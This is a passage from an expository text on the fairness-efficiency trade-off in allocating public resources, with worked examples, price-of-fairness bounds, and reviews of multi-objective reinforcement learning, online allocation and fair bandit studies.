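The right-hand side is a straight line through the winning policy that falls by w per unit of fairness, and no policy lies above it. One more unit of fairness therefore lowers total reward by at least w, and one less raises it by at most w. Where the frontier is smooth, the line is its tangent, and w is exactly the rate at which total reward falls there as fairness increases.

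A floor leads to the same number. Solvers usually handle a floor by putting a price μ on fairness and adjusting it until the best policy just meets the floor. This price is the floor's multiplier, and the planner's objective becomes

T(π) + μ(F(π) − c).

Since μc is the same for every policy, the planner is in effect using a fairness weight of μ. The multiplier μ is therefore the steepness of the frontier at c. If a solver returns a multiplier of 1.5, raising the floor by 0.1 will reduce total reward by about 0.15.

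This works only for small changes on a smooth stretch of a frontier without dents. At a corner, the efficiency lost by adding a little fairness differs from the efficiency gained by giving up the same amount. The even split is such a corner, with a slope of 1 on the utilitarian side and 2 on the max-min side. A solver could report any multiplier between 1 and 2 there, and a planner who used 1.5 to estimate the efficiency lost by adding fairness would underestimate the loss.

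### Policies that no weight can find

A fourth policy with benefits of 2 and 9.5 would add the point (2, 11.5). No other policy dominates it, because the utilitarian policy is less fair and the other two have lower totals. Yet its score, 11.5 + 2w, is not the highest at any weight. It comes closest at w = 1, where it scores 13.5 and the utilitarian policy and the even split both score 14. At lower weights it falls further behind the utilitarian policy, and at higher weights it falls further behind the even split.

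A weight sweep misses the fourth policy because it finds only policies on the outer edge of the set, where a straight ruler could touch the set from above. The fourth policy is in a dent, half a unit below the straight line from (1, 13) to (3, 11), which passes through (2, 12). More closely spaced weights would still miss it. Setting a floor of 2 finds the fourth policy, because that policy has the highest total of all those that give each group at least 2.

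Alpha-fairness also misses the fourth policy, but it can select policies in shallow dents in the frontier because its lines of equal welfare are curved. If the fourth policy's benefits were 2 and 9.9, with a total of 11.9, an α of about 0.42 would select it, but there would still be no weight that did.

Dents are likely whenever a service hands out whole items, such as monitors or flats, but they can also occur when the resource divides smoothly. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations*, Li, Motoki and Zhang (2024) study a body that buys electricity for a group of users, where buying more raises the price for everyone. Even with two users and simple quadratic utilities, the set of achievable benefits can curve inwards. A service that saw only the results of a weight sweep might believe it had to choose between a benefit of 1 and a benefit of 3 for the worst-off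 recipient, when 2 was also available.

### What lotteries do to the frontier

Lotteries fill in the dents. If the planner may draw lots between divisions and judges fairness by expected benefits (ex ante), every division in the example satisfies u₂ = 14 − 2u₁. As long as group 1 is the worse off, the total is u₁ + u₂ = 14 − u₁, so the frontier becomes the straight line

total = 14 − worst-off benefit,

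from (1, 13) to (4.67, 9.33), where the two groups' expected benefits are equal. The even split at (3, 11) is on the line. The fourth policy at (2, 11.5) is below it, and a lottery with an expected worst-off benefit of 2 and a total of 12 now dominates it. The old max-min division at (4, 9) is no longer on the frontier either, since the end of the line beats it on both counts.

A weight sweep now finds only the two ends. The line falls by exactly 1 for each unit of fairness, so every weight below 1 selects the utilitarian policy and every weight above 1 selects the equal one. At a weight of exactly 1, all the policies on the line tie. A planner who saw two isolated points might conclude that the service faced an all-or-nothing choice, but could fill the gap by drawing lots between the two policies. A floor sweep reaches every point on the line directly. So does alpha-fairness, which keeps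 group 2's expected benefit at 2^(1/α) times group 1's once α is above about 0.28:

| α | Worst-off benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 11.67 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 10.50 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 9.90 |
| 5 | 4.45 | 9.55 |
| ∞ | 4.67 | 9.33 |

The frontier has a different shape if fairness means the average benefit of whoever is worse off after the draw (ex post). A lottery between two divisions then lies on the straight line between their points. The frontier runs from (1, 13) to the even split at (3, 11), where it bends, and then to (4, 9), the max-min division, which is on the frontier again. A chart that includes lotteries must therefore state which standard of fairness it uses.

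Economists often use the same name for a different frontier, with each group's benefit on its own axis. A division is on that frontier if neither group can gain without the other losing. The division with benefits of 5 and 4 is on it, even though lotteries allow both a higher total and a higher benefit for the worse-off group. Li and colleagues likewise note that, for their users, part of this frontier is neither efficient nor fair, and that a sweep of α covers only the part between the utilitarian and max-min points.

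### Reading the curve

The best place to start is the service's present policy. Suppose it gives the two groups benefits of 2 and 8, which puts it at the point (2, 10). The even split is better on both axes, so the service can improve without deciding how much fairness is worth. Arguing over fairness and efficiency at this stage is premature, because the two conflict only once the service reaches the frontier.

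Where the frontier is flat, a large gain in fairness reduces total reward only a little. Where it is steep, even a small gain reduces total reward a lot. A bend marks a change in how much total reward we give up per unit of fairness, such as the doubling at the even split in the ex post version of the example. The bend alone doesn't determine where to stop. Someone who thinks a unit of benefit to the worse-off group is worth three units of total reward should go past it. On a smooth curve, the place where the bend looks sharpest also depends on the scales of the axes.

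An axis that doesn't start at zero can also mislead. If the vertical axis in the example runs from 9 to 13, moving to the even split appears to lose half of the total, when it actually loses 15.4%. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) avoids this by plotting two percentages, the price of fairness and the price of efficiency. The price of efficiency is the percentage by which a policy leaves the worst-off recipient's benefit below the highest level achievable. With whole units, it is 75% for the utilitarian policy, 25% for the even split and 0 for max-min.

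Equal increases in a setting produce unequal changes in fairness. In the lottery example, raising α from 0.5 to 1 adds 1.17 to the worst-off benefit, while raising it from 2 to 5 adds only 0.35. Bertsimas and colleagues conclude from worst-case curves for four parties that a manager should consider only α between about 0.5 and 2, or one of the two extremes. Those values are a reasonable place to start a sweep, though a particular programme can be far from its worst case.

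The measure of fairness also determines which policies appear on the frontier. Suppose there are no lotteries, units can be split only into halves, and the planner measures unfairness by the gap between the groups. Giving group 1 one and a half units and throwing away the remaining half unit leaves both groups with a benefit of 4. No other division into half units closes the gap, so this one is on the frontier, even though group 2 could have had the wasted half unit without taking anything from group 1. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, object to fairness constraints because a constraint on the gap can leave both groups worse off than they need be. They first rule out any policy if another would help one group without harming the other, and then choose the fairest of those left. If the planner instead measures fairness by the worst-off benefit, this kind of waste never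 helps. Giving group 2 the spare half unit keeps the worst-off benefit at 4 and raises the total from 8 to 10.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, point out that a frontier by itself leaves decision-makers with many efficient policies and no guidance on how to weigh them. The slope shows how much efficiency must be given up for more fairness, but whether to accept that loss is an ethical judgement.

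### The curve for a larger budget

Adding a third unit to the two-group example moves the whole frontier outwards, but the service must still choose a point on it. The planner could now reach benefits of 5 and 8. The total would be 13, the same as under the utilitarian policy with two units, and the worse-off group would have 5 instead of 1. The three-unit frontier consists of (1, 17), (3, 15) and (5, 13), where the first number is the worse-off group's benefit and the second is the total. The fairest policy therefore still gives up 4 of a possible 17, or about 24%.

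To see the value of the budget, the planner plots the best total against the number of units. The total is 5 with no units, 9 with one, 13 with two and 17 with three, so the slope is 4 per unit. The Whittle method makes the same comparison through its price λ for each unit of help. Niño-Mora (2026) calls this the resource price in *Threshold-indexability of restless bandits with real interval state spaces*. Raising λ from zero shows how reward falls as the programme shrinks, much as raising the fairness weight shows how reward falls as the programme becomes fairer.

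The two slopes together can inform a budget request. Moving from the even split to max-min lowers the total by 2. One more unit adds as much as 4, and at that rate half a unit would restore the total. A manager who confused the two curves might credit the allocation rule with a gain that came from new money.

### Finding the policies when there are many rounds

Each sweep requires the planner to find the best policy for a given setting, which is the hard part when there are many rounds. If the score is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights fixed in advance, the planner can add it up round by round and use ordinary methods. The benefit of the worst-off group can't be added up this way, because nobody knows which group will be worst off until the end. In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Multi-objective reinforcement learning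 keeps a separate running reward for each group and looks for a whole set of policies.

For small problems, the frontier can be computed exactly. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies obey linear equations, so the achievable long-run averages form a convex solid with flat faces. Each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, and policies at neighbouring corners of the set of frequencies differ in only one state. Software can therefore trace the frontier by changing one decision at a time. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) describes a similar structure for discounted rewards.

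For any fixed set of weights, at least one corner of the frontier is optimal, so a sweep over weights cannot trace the whole frontier. To reach a point on the edge between two corners, the planner randomises between their policies only in the state where they differ. The right probability depends on how often each policy visits that state. Suppose the planner wants results halfway between policies A and B, and the system is in that state 10% of the time under A and 30% under B. The planner should then follow A on 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 25%, of visits. Because this randomisation repeats throughout the programme, the groups receive close to the halfway results over a long run, whereas a single coin toss at the start would give them the results of either A or B. However, a phone programme has far too many joint states for this exact method.

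Larger problems require approximation, and several recent methods save effort by not learning the unfair part of the frontier. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) sort the groups' benefits from lowest to highest and compare running totals: the lowest benefit, the sum of the lowest two, and so on. They keep a policy only if no other policy is at least as good on every running total and better on at least one. Benefits of 8 and 0 give running totals of 0 and 8, while benefits of 5 and 3 give 3 and 8, so the second policy eliminates the first. For two groups, the running totals are the worst-off group's benefit and the total benefit, which are the axes of the example here.

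The method trains one neural network that takes the current state and a desired result for each group, and outputs the probability of choosing each action. A parameter between 0 and 1 controls how strictly the method screens out unequal policies. In tests on transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam, it did better than common alternatives, particularly with many groups.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a network to maximise a Gini welfare function, which ranks benefits from lowest to highest and gives them decreasing weights. With two groups and weights a > b, this is the same as using w = (a − b)/b in a weight sweep. For example, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 correspond to w = 1.

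They also show that policies with a memory can do at least as well as those without one. In their example, two groups have received 10 and 0 so far, and the planner can now either give the second group 10 or give each group 5. The first option leaves both groups with a total of 10, while the second leaves them with 15 and 5. The equal division seems fairer only if past rewards are ignored. Randomised policies also do at least as well as deterministic ones, for the same reason that lotteries helped above.

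In simulations of species conservation, resource gathering and web advertising, their methods achieved the highest Gini welfare. They also measured how much of the space of outcomes each method's frontier covered. In resource gathering, their version with both memory and randomisation covered clearly more than the best rival (24.4 against 17.5, in the study's units), but in advertising the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. None of the three is a public service, so the results are better evidence about the search method than about how much efficiency a clinic would lose by being fairer.

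A service may not need the whole frontier. Kim, Moondra and colleagues look for a short list of policies that includes a near-best one for any degree of inequality aversion the decision-makers choose. They use a family of averages with a parameter p, which ranks policies as alpha-fairness does with α = 1 − p. Their algorithm starts near the max-min end and finds the best policy there. It then searches for the largest p at which that policy still achieves, say, 90% of the best possible welfare, finds the best policy at that p, and repeats the process until it reaches the utilitarian end.

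In the two-group example with whole units, the even split alone always achieves at least 75% of the best welfare, and adding the max-min division raises this to about 85%. On data from ARMMAN's health calls in India, Kim and colleagues found that one well-chosen policy guaranteed 92.4% of the best welfare, two guaranteed 98.2% and seven matched the best at every p they checked. Seven policies picked at random guaranteed only 66.7%. Here "best" means the best of a fixed set of already trained policies, from which all the candidates came. A short list is far easier to present to a committee than a continuous curve, particularly since Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy.

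Some services have only past records to learn from. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, maximise a welfare function directly from a fixed dataset, without searching over weights. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a re-examination of that method, explains that this matters because a planner with no simulator and no live trial cannot test a policy for each weight. Each run gives a policy for one welfare function, so the planner still has to vary α to get a frontier. Kumar and Yeoh avoid new training by taking existing estimates of each action's long-run value to each person and adding a bonus for actions that would make accumulated benefits fairer. A further correction discourages people who are already well off from taking resources that others need more.

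### Errors in the frontier

A frontier estimated from data has a margin of error, although charts often leave it out. Viviano and Bradic analyse this for a single round of help with two groups, using records of n people, some of whom received the help and some of whom did not. They put each group's average gain on its own axis, and proceed as follows:

1. Take about √n equally spaced weights between 0 and 1, so 100 weights for 10,000 people.
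2. For each weight, find the highest weighted sum of the two groups' estimated gains that any permitted policy achieves.
3. Keep every policy that comes within a small margin of the highest sum for at least one weight.
4. Choose the fairest of the policies that remain.

The third step turns the frontier into a set of linear constraints, which standard optimisation software can handle. With a suitable margin, the policies kept include all the truly efficient ones with high probability. Both the margin and the error in the estimated frontier shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the data, so halving either takes four times as many people. The error is larger when the planner considers more complicated rules. These guarantees require that everyone in the data had a real chance of both getting and not getting the help. Because the method relies on weights, it finds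 the whole frontier only if the achievable set is convex, meaning its boundary never curves inward.

In sequential problems the data must cover what happens after each action in each state. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) asks how many samples from a simulator are enough to learn a good policy for every possible weight at once. The answer is roughly proportional to

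(S A H³ / ε²) × min{S, log(em)},

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the effective number of rounds, ε the permitted error and m the number of separate rewards. Covering many groups is surprisingly cheap: going from 2 rewards to 100 multiplies the last factor by at most about 3.3. A longer horizon is not, since doubling H requires eight times the data. The number of states again rules out a direct application to a whole phone programme, unless the planner can use the fact that patients change independently.

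Noise also makes the best points look too good. If ten policies all have a true total of 11, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 12.5. With a hundred policies it will average about 13.5. An estimated frontier keeps the policies that look best, so it tends to include policies whose totals were overestimated and to lie outside the true frontier. This can also distort the price of fairness. The planner usually chooses the utilitarian policy from a larger set than the fair one, so its estimated total may be more inflated, which would make the loss from fairness look larger than it is. The remedy is to choose the policies with one half of the data, or one set of simulation runs, and measure them with the other. Viviano and Bradic's bounds hold for all permitted policies at once, so they also limit how much chance can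 inflate the estimate for the chosen policy.

More data or simulation runs can make the estimated frontier more precise, but they do not correct a wrong model. Suppose a unit really adds 3 to group 2's benefit and not 4. The three whole-unit divisions are then at (1, 11), (3, 10) and (4, 9), and the price of the even split is 9.1% instead of 15.4%. The highest-scoring policy changes at weights of 0.5 and 1. A planner using a weight of 1.5 would choose the even split from the wrong model, although max-min actually has the highest score. A floor of 3 would still lead to the right policy here, because the mistake concerns only group 2. If the planner had overestimated what a unit does for group 1, the service could have missed its floor without knowing. It is therefore worth redrawing the frontier under several plausible models to see which conclusions hold.

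The choice of past cases can be as contentious as the choice of model. When US air traffic controllers reallocate landing slots in bad weather, the shape of the trade-off depends on which days the analyst uses. Bertsimas and colleagues expect that the airlines would fight over which days to include, and that a value of α based on past days might fail in an unprecedented disruption. They argue instead for choosing α from worst-case bounds, which hold for any day that meets a few general conditions.

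## What theorems prove about the cost

A worst-case bound gives the largest share of total reward that a fairness rule can cost in any problem of a given kind, so a service can use one before it has collected any data. Bertsimas and colleagues proved bounds that depend only on n, the number of people or groups sharing the resource. Their main theorem has two conditions. All parties must have the same maximum benefit, meaning the most that any available policy could give them. The set of achievable benefits must also be convex (and bounded), so that a planner who can achieve two combinations of benefits can achieve any mixture of them. The price of fairness is then at most

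1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, and

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

| Parties | Proportional fairness | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 36% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Two parties can therefore share any resource fairly with little loss of efficiency. For a hundred parties, the theorem allows almost any loss. It applies to whole programmes as well as single divisions, because a planner can treat a year of phone calls as one division in which each policy gives every patient an expected number of weeks of listening.

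The bounds are high because losses that large can occur. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a communication network with three links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Three short connections use one link each, and two long ones use all three. The utilitarian policy gives each short connection a full link and the long ones nothing, for a total of 3. Max-min fairness gives all five connections a third of a link, for a total of 1.67. The loss is 44%, which equals the bound for five parties. A hospital would face the same tradeoff if a few patients each needed a slot in every department while the rest each needed a slot in only one.

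### Why the max-min bound holds

Scale the benefits so that each party's maximum is 1, and let φ be the highest benefit that all n parties can have at once. Because the achievable set is convex, a flat surface can touch it at that point with the whole set on one side. This supporting hyperplane gives each party a weight. The weights add up to 1, and no achievable combination of benefits has a weighted sum above φ. The rest follows in four steps:

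1. Each party could get a benefit of 1 by itself, so no party's weight is above φ.
2. The total cannot be higher than if the planner fully served the parties with the smallest weights until those weights added up to φ.
3. The remaining weights then add up to 1 − φ. Since none is above φ, the planner has left out the equivalent of at least (1 − φ)/φ parties, and the total is at most n − (1 − φ)/φ.
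4. The max-min total is at least nφ. Divided by the limit in step 3, this is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where the ratio is 4n/(n + 1)².

For two parties, the worst φ is 2/3. Suppose one allocation gives the first party its full benefit of 1 and the second party 0.5, while equal treatment gives each 0.67. Equal treatment then lowers the total from 1.5 to 1.33, a loss of 11.1%.

Without convexity there may be no such surface, and the bound fails. In the earlier example of two people and a resource that loses most of its value when split, fairness reduced the total by 90%, far above the 11.1% bound for two parties. Lotteries make the set convex again, but the theorem then applies to expected benefits. For flats, organs and other indivisible goods, the bounds therefore limit only the loss from fairness before the lottery is drawn (ex ante), and the loss afterwards (ex post) can be far higher.

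Lotteries can also avoid the worst losses. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that an equal mixture of the utilitarian, proportional and max-min policies is within a factor of three of the best on each of the three criteria. With 100 parties, max-min fairness alone might keep only 4% of the maximum total benefit, while the mixture keeps at least a third and gives the worst-off party at least a third of its max-min benefit. The mixture may not be on the Pareto frontier, so a planner might do better.

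### Tighter bounds and unequal maximums

The 2011 bound for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a square number. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, found the exact worst case for every n. For two parties, the worst-case loss is 6.7%, compared with the 2011 bound of 8.6%. For example, a loss of this size occurs when the utilitarian policy gives benefits of 1 and 0.27 while proportional fairness gives 0.68 and 0.5. The max-min bound was already exact.

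Their results for unequal maximums matter more to a public service because, as Cao and colleagues note, a planner cannot simply rescale benefits such as life-years to a common maximum. When maximums differ, the max-min bound of Bertsimas and colleagues, for the version that gives parties equal shares of their own maximums, becomes

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² × (average maximum / largest maximum).

In the two-group example with lotteries, the maximums are 5 and 12, so the bound rises from 11.1% to 37%. The actual loss under this rule is 16.8%.

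Cao and colleagues proved exact bounds for any set of maximums and found that the loss can be greatest when one party has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones. Suppose a drug supply could give one patient 20 more years of life or any one of 99 others at most a week, with benefits proportional to the dose. Equal doses would give the first patient 0.2 years and the others almost nothing, a loss of about 99%. In such cases proportional fairness also loses much of its advantage. When the number of parties, n, is large, the share of the total that remains in the worst case is roughly proportional to 1/n under both rules.

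### Food for people who have not arrived yet

The bounds so far assume that the planner knows what every party could gain. The food truck's operator does not know how many people will be waiting at later stops, and Sinclair and colleagues proved that this uncertainty creates a trade-off between reducing envy and reducing waste. They measure efficiency by the food left on the truck at the end, so their results are not prices of fairness in the sense used above.

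Their truck makes T stops with a stock that is larger when there are more stops. From past visits, the operator knows the expected number of people at each stop and how much it varies. If shares may differ by at most L, or may be at most L away from what would have been fair in hindsight, then, ignoring constants, the waste is at least

min(√T, 1/L).

The operator also cannot keep everyone's share closer than about 1/√T to the fair share. This is because the total number of people typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to √T, and the operator has to serve the first stop before learning whether the total will be above or below that value.

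The waste has a similar cause. A limit on envy keeps every share between a lower and an upper amount, so the operator must reserve the lower amount for each person who might still come. With about 1/L² stops to go, the number of people still to come is uncertain by about 1/L. If few come, the food reserved for the others is left over, and raising the remaining shares by L, the most the limit allows, uses only part of it.

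Sinclair and colleagues' algorithm, Guarded-Hope, reaches any point on this curve, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

1. Before setting out, the operator calculates a lower share that the stock would cover even with a high turnout, and an upper share that is L higher.
2. At each stop, the operator checks whether the stock covers the upper share for everyone present plus the lower share for the highest plausible number still to come. If it does, everyone present gets the upper share.
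3. Otherwise everyone present gets the lower share. If the stock cannot cover even that, they divide what is left equally.

Suppose the truck carries 2,000 kg to 100 stops, with an average of 20 people at each and a standard deviation of 10. The total turnout then has a standard deviation of 100. An operator who allows for two standard deviations plans for 2,200 people and sets a lower share of 0.91 kg. If exactly 20 people come to every stop, giving everyone the lower share leaves 182 kg. The algorithm leaves about 42 kg if the upper share is 0.1 kg higher than the lower one and about 22 kg if it is 0.2 kg higher, so doubling the permitted envy roughly halves the waste, as the theorem predicts.

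Guarded-Hope wastes less because of when it gives out the extra food. An operator who used a larger L only to set a more cautious share for everybody would waste more. With 1,000 stops and an L of 0.1, that policy wastes on the order of 100 units of food, and Guarded-Hope on the order of 10. In simulations with invented demand and with data from mobile food pantries, Guarded-Hope produced much less waste and envy than either fixed cautious shares or heuristics based on the assumption that demand will match the forecast.

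Under these results, larger operations waste a smaller share of their stock. If waste is on the order of √T and stock is on the order of T, the wasted share is about 1/√T, or 10% at 100 stops and 1% at 10,000, ignoring constants. However, this depends on high turnout at some stops offsetting low turnout at others. A factory closure or an epidemic raises demand everywhere at once, and the guarantee then holds only if the operator can recognise the shock early enough to revise the forecast.

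### Spreading equal treatment over several rounds

Lodi and colleagues show how equal treatment can sacrifice less total benefit over a longer horizon when the same people are present in every round. In one of their examples, four people form two pairs, and the planner has three units per round. Each unit gives a benefit of 1 to both members of the pair that receives it. To treat everyone equally in a single round, the planner must give one unit to each pair and waste the third, which reduces the total benefit from 6 to 4, a loss of 33%. Over two rounds, the planner can give all three units to the first pair and then all three to the second, so everyone ends up with 3 and nothing is wasted. Giving the first pair two units and the second pair one, then reversing the split in the next round, produces the same totals with a smaller gap in each round.

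A longer horizon does not always eliminate the loss. Suppose there is one indivisible unit per round, worth 2 to one person and 1 to another. In a single round, the planner can treat them equally only by giving the unit to nobody. In three rounds, the first person can have it once and the second person twice, so both get 2. The loss falls from 100% to 33%, but a longer horizon cannot lower it further, because equality requires giving the second person two thirds of the units.

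Lodi and colleagues also prove that extra rounds cannot make the outcome any more equal if the planner can already mix allocations freely within a round and benefits are a linear function of the allocation. The average of several rounds' allocations is then itself an allocation that the planner could have made in one round. This is why max-min fairness lost 28.2% in the two-group example both with a one-round lottery and with rotating whole units over six rounds. The rotation mixes the same allocations as the lottery, but it evens out what people actually receive and not only their chances.

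Exact equality can take a long time. If there are a whole units per round, each worth a whole number τᵢ to person i, it takes at least

(1/a) Σᵢ M/τᵢ rounds, rounded up,

where M is the least common multiple of the τᵢ. With one unit a week worth 7, 5 or 3 depending on who gets it, M is 105 and equality takes 71 weeks, longer than a pregnancy. Near-equality comes much sooner. Lodi and colleagues give an example with two people in which exact equality takes 1,109 rounds, although the gap is about 13% after five rounds and below 0.1% after 15.

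The planner also has to look ahead. In another of their examples, one option gives person 1 a tiny benefit ε and the others nothing. A second option gives person 2 a benefit of 1 and person 1 a benefit of 0.5, and a third gives person 3 a benefit of 1 and person 1 a benefit of 0.5. Using the second and third options once each gives all three people a benefit of 1. But a planner who minimises the gap after every round will choose the first option every time, because either of the others would create a gap of 1. After two rounds the total benefit is 2ε instead of 3. A service that corrects inequality week by week, without planning for later weeks, can therefore keep people nearly equal while giving them almost nothing.

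All of these examples add up benefits across rounds, which is reasonable for ambulance cover but not for a patient who leaves the programme before her turn.

### Investing in a group that lags behind

Help can also change what people can gain later, as in Jabbari and Wang's lending model, where the fairness constraint limits the gap between two groups' average credit scores. They prove that the price of fairness over a single round can approach 1 even when the groups are almost identical.

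In their example, nearly everyone in both groups is a bad risk whom a loan would be expected to harm. A small fraction of group A always repays, and an equally small fraction of group B repays half the time. Lending to that fraction of group B loses the lender a little money and leaves those borrowers' average score unchanged. Every loan to the good borrowers in group A therefore widens the gap, and no sensible loan can raise group B's average score. If the permitted gap is narrow enough, the lender can comply only by turning away good borrowers in group A, and the remaining profit shrinks in proportion to the permitted gap.

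Viviano and Bradic's objection to constraints on gaps between groups applies here, since refusing loans to group A does not help group B. A planner who instead maximised the average score of the worse-off group would have no reason to refuse those loans, and no efficiency would be lost.

Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be low over many rounds under "investment" policies, which lend wherever scores are likely to grow and which did well in their simulation. The proof relies on a ceiling on scores, because people who reach it keep earning the lender the maximum profit. In one version, the lender stops lending to anyone who fails. With a probability of at least 99%, given enough rounds, the gap between the groups narrows and the price falls to roughly the probability that a promising borrower fails. In another version, the price is zero because the lender makes several loans to each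 person before updating the score, so good and bad luck average out.

Both results allow a gap at least as large as the average score of the people whom the lender never selects. The fairness guarantee thus leaves out anyone who is unlikely to improve, although people who respond poorly to help are among those a health service may most want to protect. Several other assumptions also fit a health service badly:

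| Lending model | Programme of health calls |
|---|---|
| The lender can afford every worthwhile loan | Staff can make only K calls a week |
| People who are not selected keep their scores | Patients lapse and recover without calls |
| In the first version, promising borrowers almost never fail | A call to a lapsed patient like A or B works 50% or 60% of the time |
| In the first version, people at the top always succeed | Even with a weekly call, a listener like A has a 5% chance of lapsing, and one like B 45% |
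| The total is the lender's profit | The total is the patients' benefit |

The budget is the most serious difference, and Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their model does not capture limited resources. With a fixed number of calls, helping one patient means not helping another. A longer horizon can then increase the efficiency lost to fairness, as it did when a call moved from patient A to patient B.

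The assumption about failures is also strict. With scores from 0 to 100 and a 10-point lead for group A, the proof requires a failure probability well below 10%. The investment policy may work under weaker assumptions in practice, since it also did well in simulations that broke one of the assumptions about success rates. A literacy course with empty places, where early lessons make later ones easier, is closer to this model than a phone programme is.

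### Protecting early patients while the service is still learning

A service that does not yet know which treatment works has to experiment, and the earliest patients bear most of the risk. Researchers model this as a bandit in which each arm is a treatment and each round brings a new patient, whereas in the phone programme each arm was a patient. With k treatments and T patients, the usual aim is to minimise regret, the gap between the best treatment's average benefit and the average benefit patients receive. This gap can be small even when the first few patients have very poor prospects.

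A fairer objective replaces the ordinary average with a power mean,

( (1/T) Σₜ mₜᵖ )^(1/p),

where mₜ is the expected benefit of patient t before the algorithm picks a treatment. As before, p corresponds to 1 − α in alpha-fairness, so the power mean runs from the ordinary average at p = 1, through the geometric mean (Nash welfare) at p = 0, towards the smallest expected benefit as p becomes very negative.

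*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) gives an example where this change matters. One treatment has a benefit of 1, and the other has a benefit of (2e)^(−T), which is practically zero, where T is the number of patients. UCB, a standard algorithm, tries each treatment once and then chooses the one with the highest plausible benefit. If it tries them in a fixed order, one patient is certain to get the useless treatment, and that alone pulls the geometric mean down to about 0.18, however many others do well. If it tries them in random order, the first two patients each have an expected benefit of about 0.5, and the geometric mean of expected benefits across 100 patients is about 0.99.

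One patient gets the useless treatment whether or not the order is random. A random order improves only the patients' prospects before the draw, so the results on early patients all concern ex ante fairness.

Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury show that Nash welfare requires little more than this. Their algorithm tries the treatments in random order until one is clearly beneficial, then switches to UCB. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is on the order of √(k/T), the same as the best possible regret for the ordinary average.

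Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, settled what happens under stricter standards, where p is negative. With q = −p, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is on the order of

√(k^max(1, q) / T),

again apart from logarithmic factors. Up to q = 1, or α = 2, the regret grows no faster with the number of treatments than it does for the ordinary average. This covers the range of α from 0.5 to 2 that *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* recommended to managers on other grounds. Beyond it, the requirements rise steeply. With ten treatments and q = 3, a trial needs about 100 times as many patients to bring regret down to the same level as at q = 1. The 2025 algorithm's guarantee would require about 1,000 times as many.

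In the proof, one of k treatments works and the others do nothing. At the start, a patient has a 1/k chance of getting the one that works, and under the power mean this leads to a penalty proportional to k^q. The algorithm learns very little until it tries that treatment, so the chance stays low for many patients. Under max-min fairness, adding more patients does not help, because the first patient is treated before the algorithm has learned anything.

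An algorithm called UCB-HARE matches this limit. It puts the treatments in random order and tries those near the top more often, to gather enough evidence on some of them quickly. Once one treatment is clearly better than no treatment, the algorithm pairs every further risky trial with a use of that treatment. In experiments on synthetic data, it outperformed methods that try all treatments equally, and its advantage grew with q.

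The "price" in the title is an increase in regret measured by the power mean, not the loss in total reward. Since the ordinary average is never below the power mean, the loss in average benefit is at most the regret in these theorems. For q up to 1, protecting early patients increases the total reward lost to learning by no more than logarithmic factors. For stricter standards, the loss in total reward may be much smaller than the theorem's regret would suggest. The results assume that no treatment is harmful on average and that the algorithm sees each patient's outcome before treating the next, which wouldn't hold for a treatment that takes months to work.

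### From the worst case to a typical programme

*Fair and Efficient Online Allocations* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the same problem with and without a worst-case assumption, which shows how much that assumption matters. Indivisible items, such as donations to a food bank, arrive one at a time, and each must be given immediately to one of several recipients. In the worst case, an adversary who knows the allocation rule chooses how much each recipient values each item. No rule that keeps envy growing more slowly than the number of items can then guarantee more efficiency than handing the items out at random. With ten recipients, an allocation that meets this guarantee could still leave all of them nearly ten times worse off than they would be under another allocation.

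If the values come from a fixed probability distribution instead, the conflict almost disappears. Benadè and colleagues give a rule under which nobody could gain without someone else losing. With high probability, it also leaves either no envy or only envy that would vanish if one item were removed from the envied share. Donors are not adversaries, so this result is the better guide for a food bank, although donations may change with the seasons, which a fixed distribution does not capture.

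The bounds for n parties exaggerate the typical cost for a different reason: they depend on the number of parties and their maximums, while the actual loss also depends on how differently people respond to help. Suppose the planner can divide the resource freely and each unit is worth τᵢ to person i. Lodi and colleagues show that equal benefits then require shares proportional to 1/τᵢ. It follows that the price of equal benefits is

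1 − (harmonic mean of the τᵢ) / (largest τᵢ).

For any number of patients, the efficiency loss is zero if everyone responds equally, and 33% if half gain 1 per unit and half gain 0.5. If 90% gain 1 and 10% gain only 0.1, the loss is 47%, so a small minority who respond poorly can account for a large loss. A service has to estimate these responses from its own records, because they cannot be derived from a theorem.

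Results about growth rates also leave out the constants. Sinclair and colleagues' lower limit on waste, for instance, is guaranteed to hold with a probability of only about one in twelve, and its constant depends on how much turnout varies. A food bank that wants a figure in kilograms has to run the algorithm on its own turnout data, as in the truck example.

Exact bounds can still expose errors in other estimates, and Cao and colleagues suggest using theirs as a cap and a benchmark. For three groups with equal maximums, max-min fairness can reduce the total reward by at most 25%. If a simulation of such a programme shows a 40% loss, either its algorithm is wasting reward or its model violates one of the theorem's conditions.

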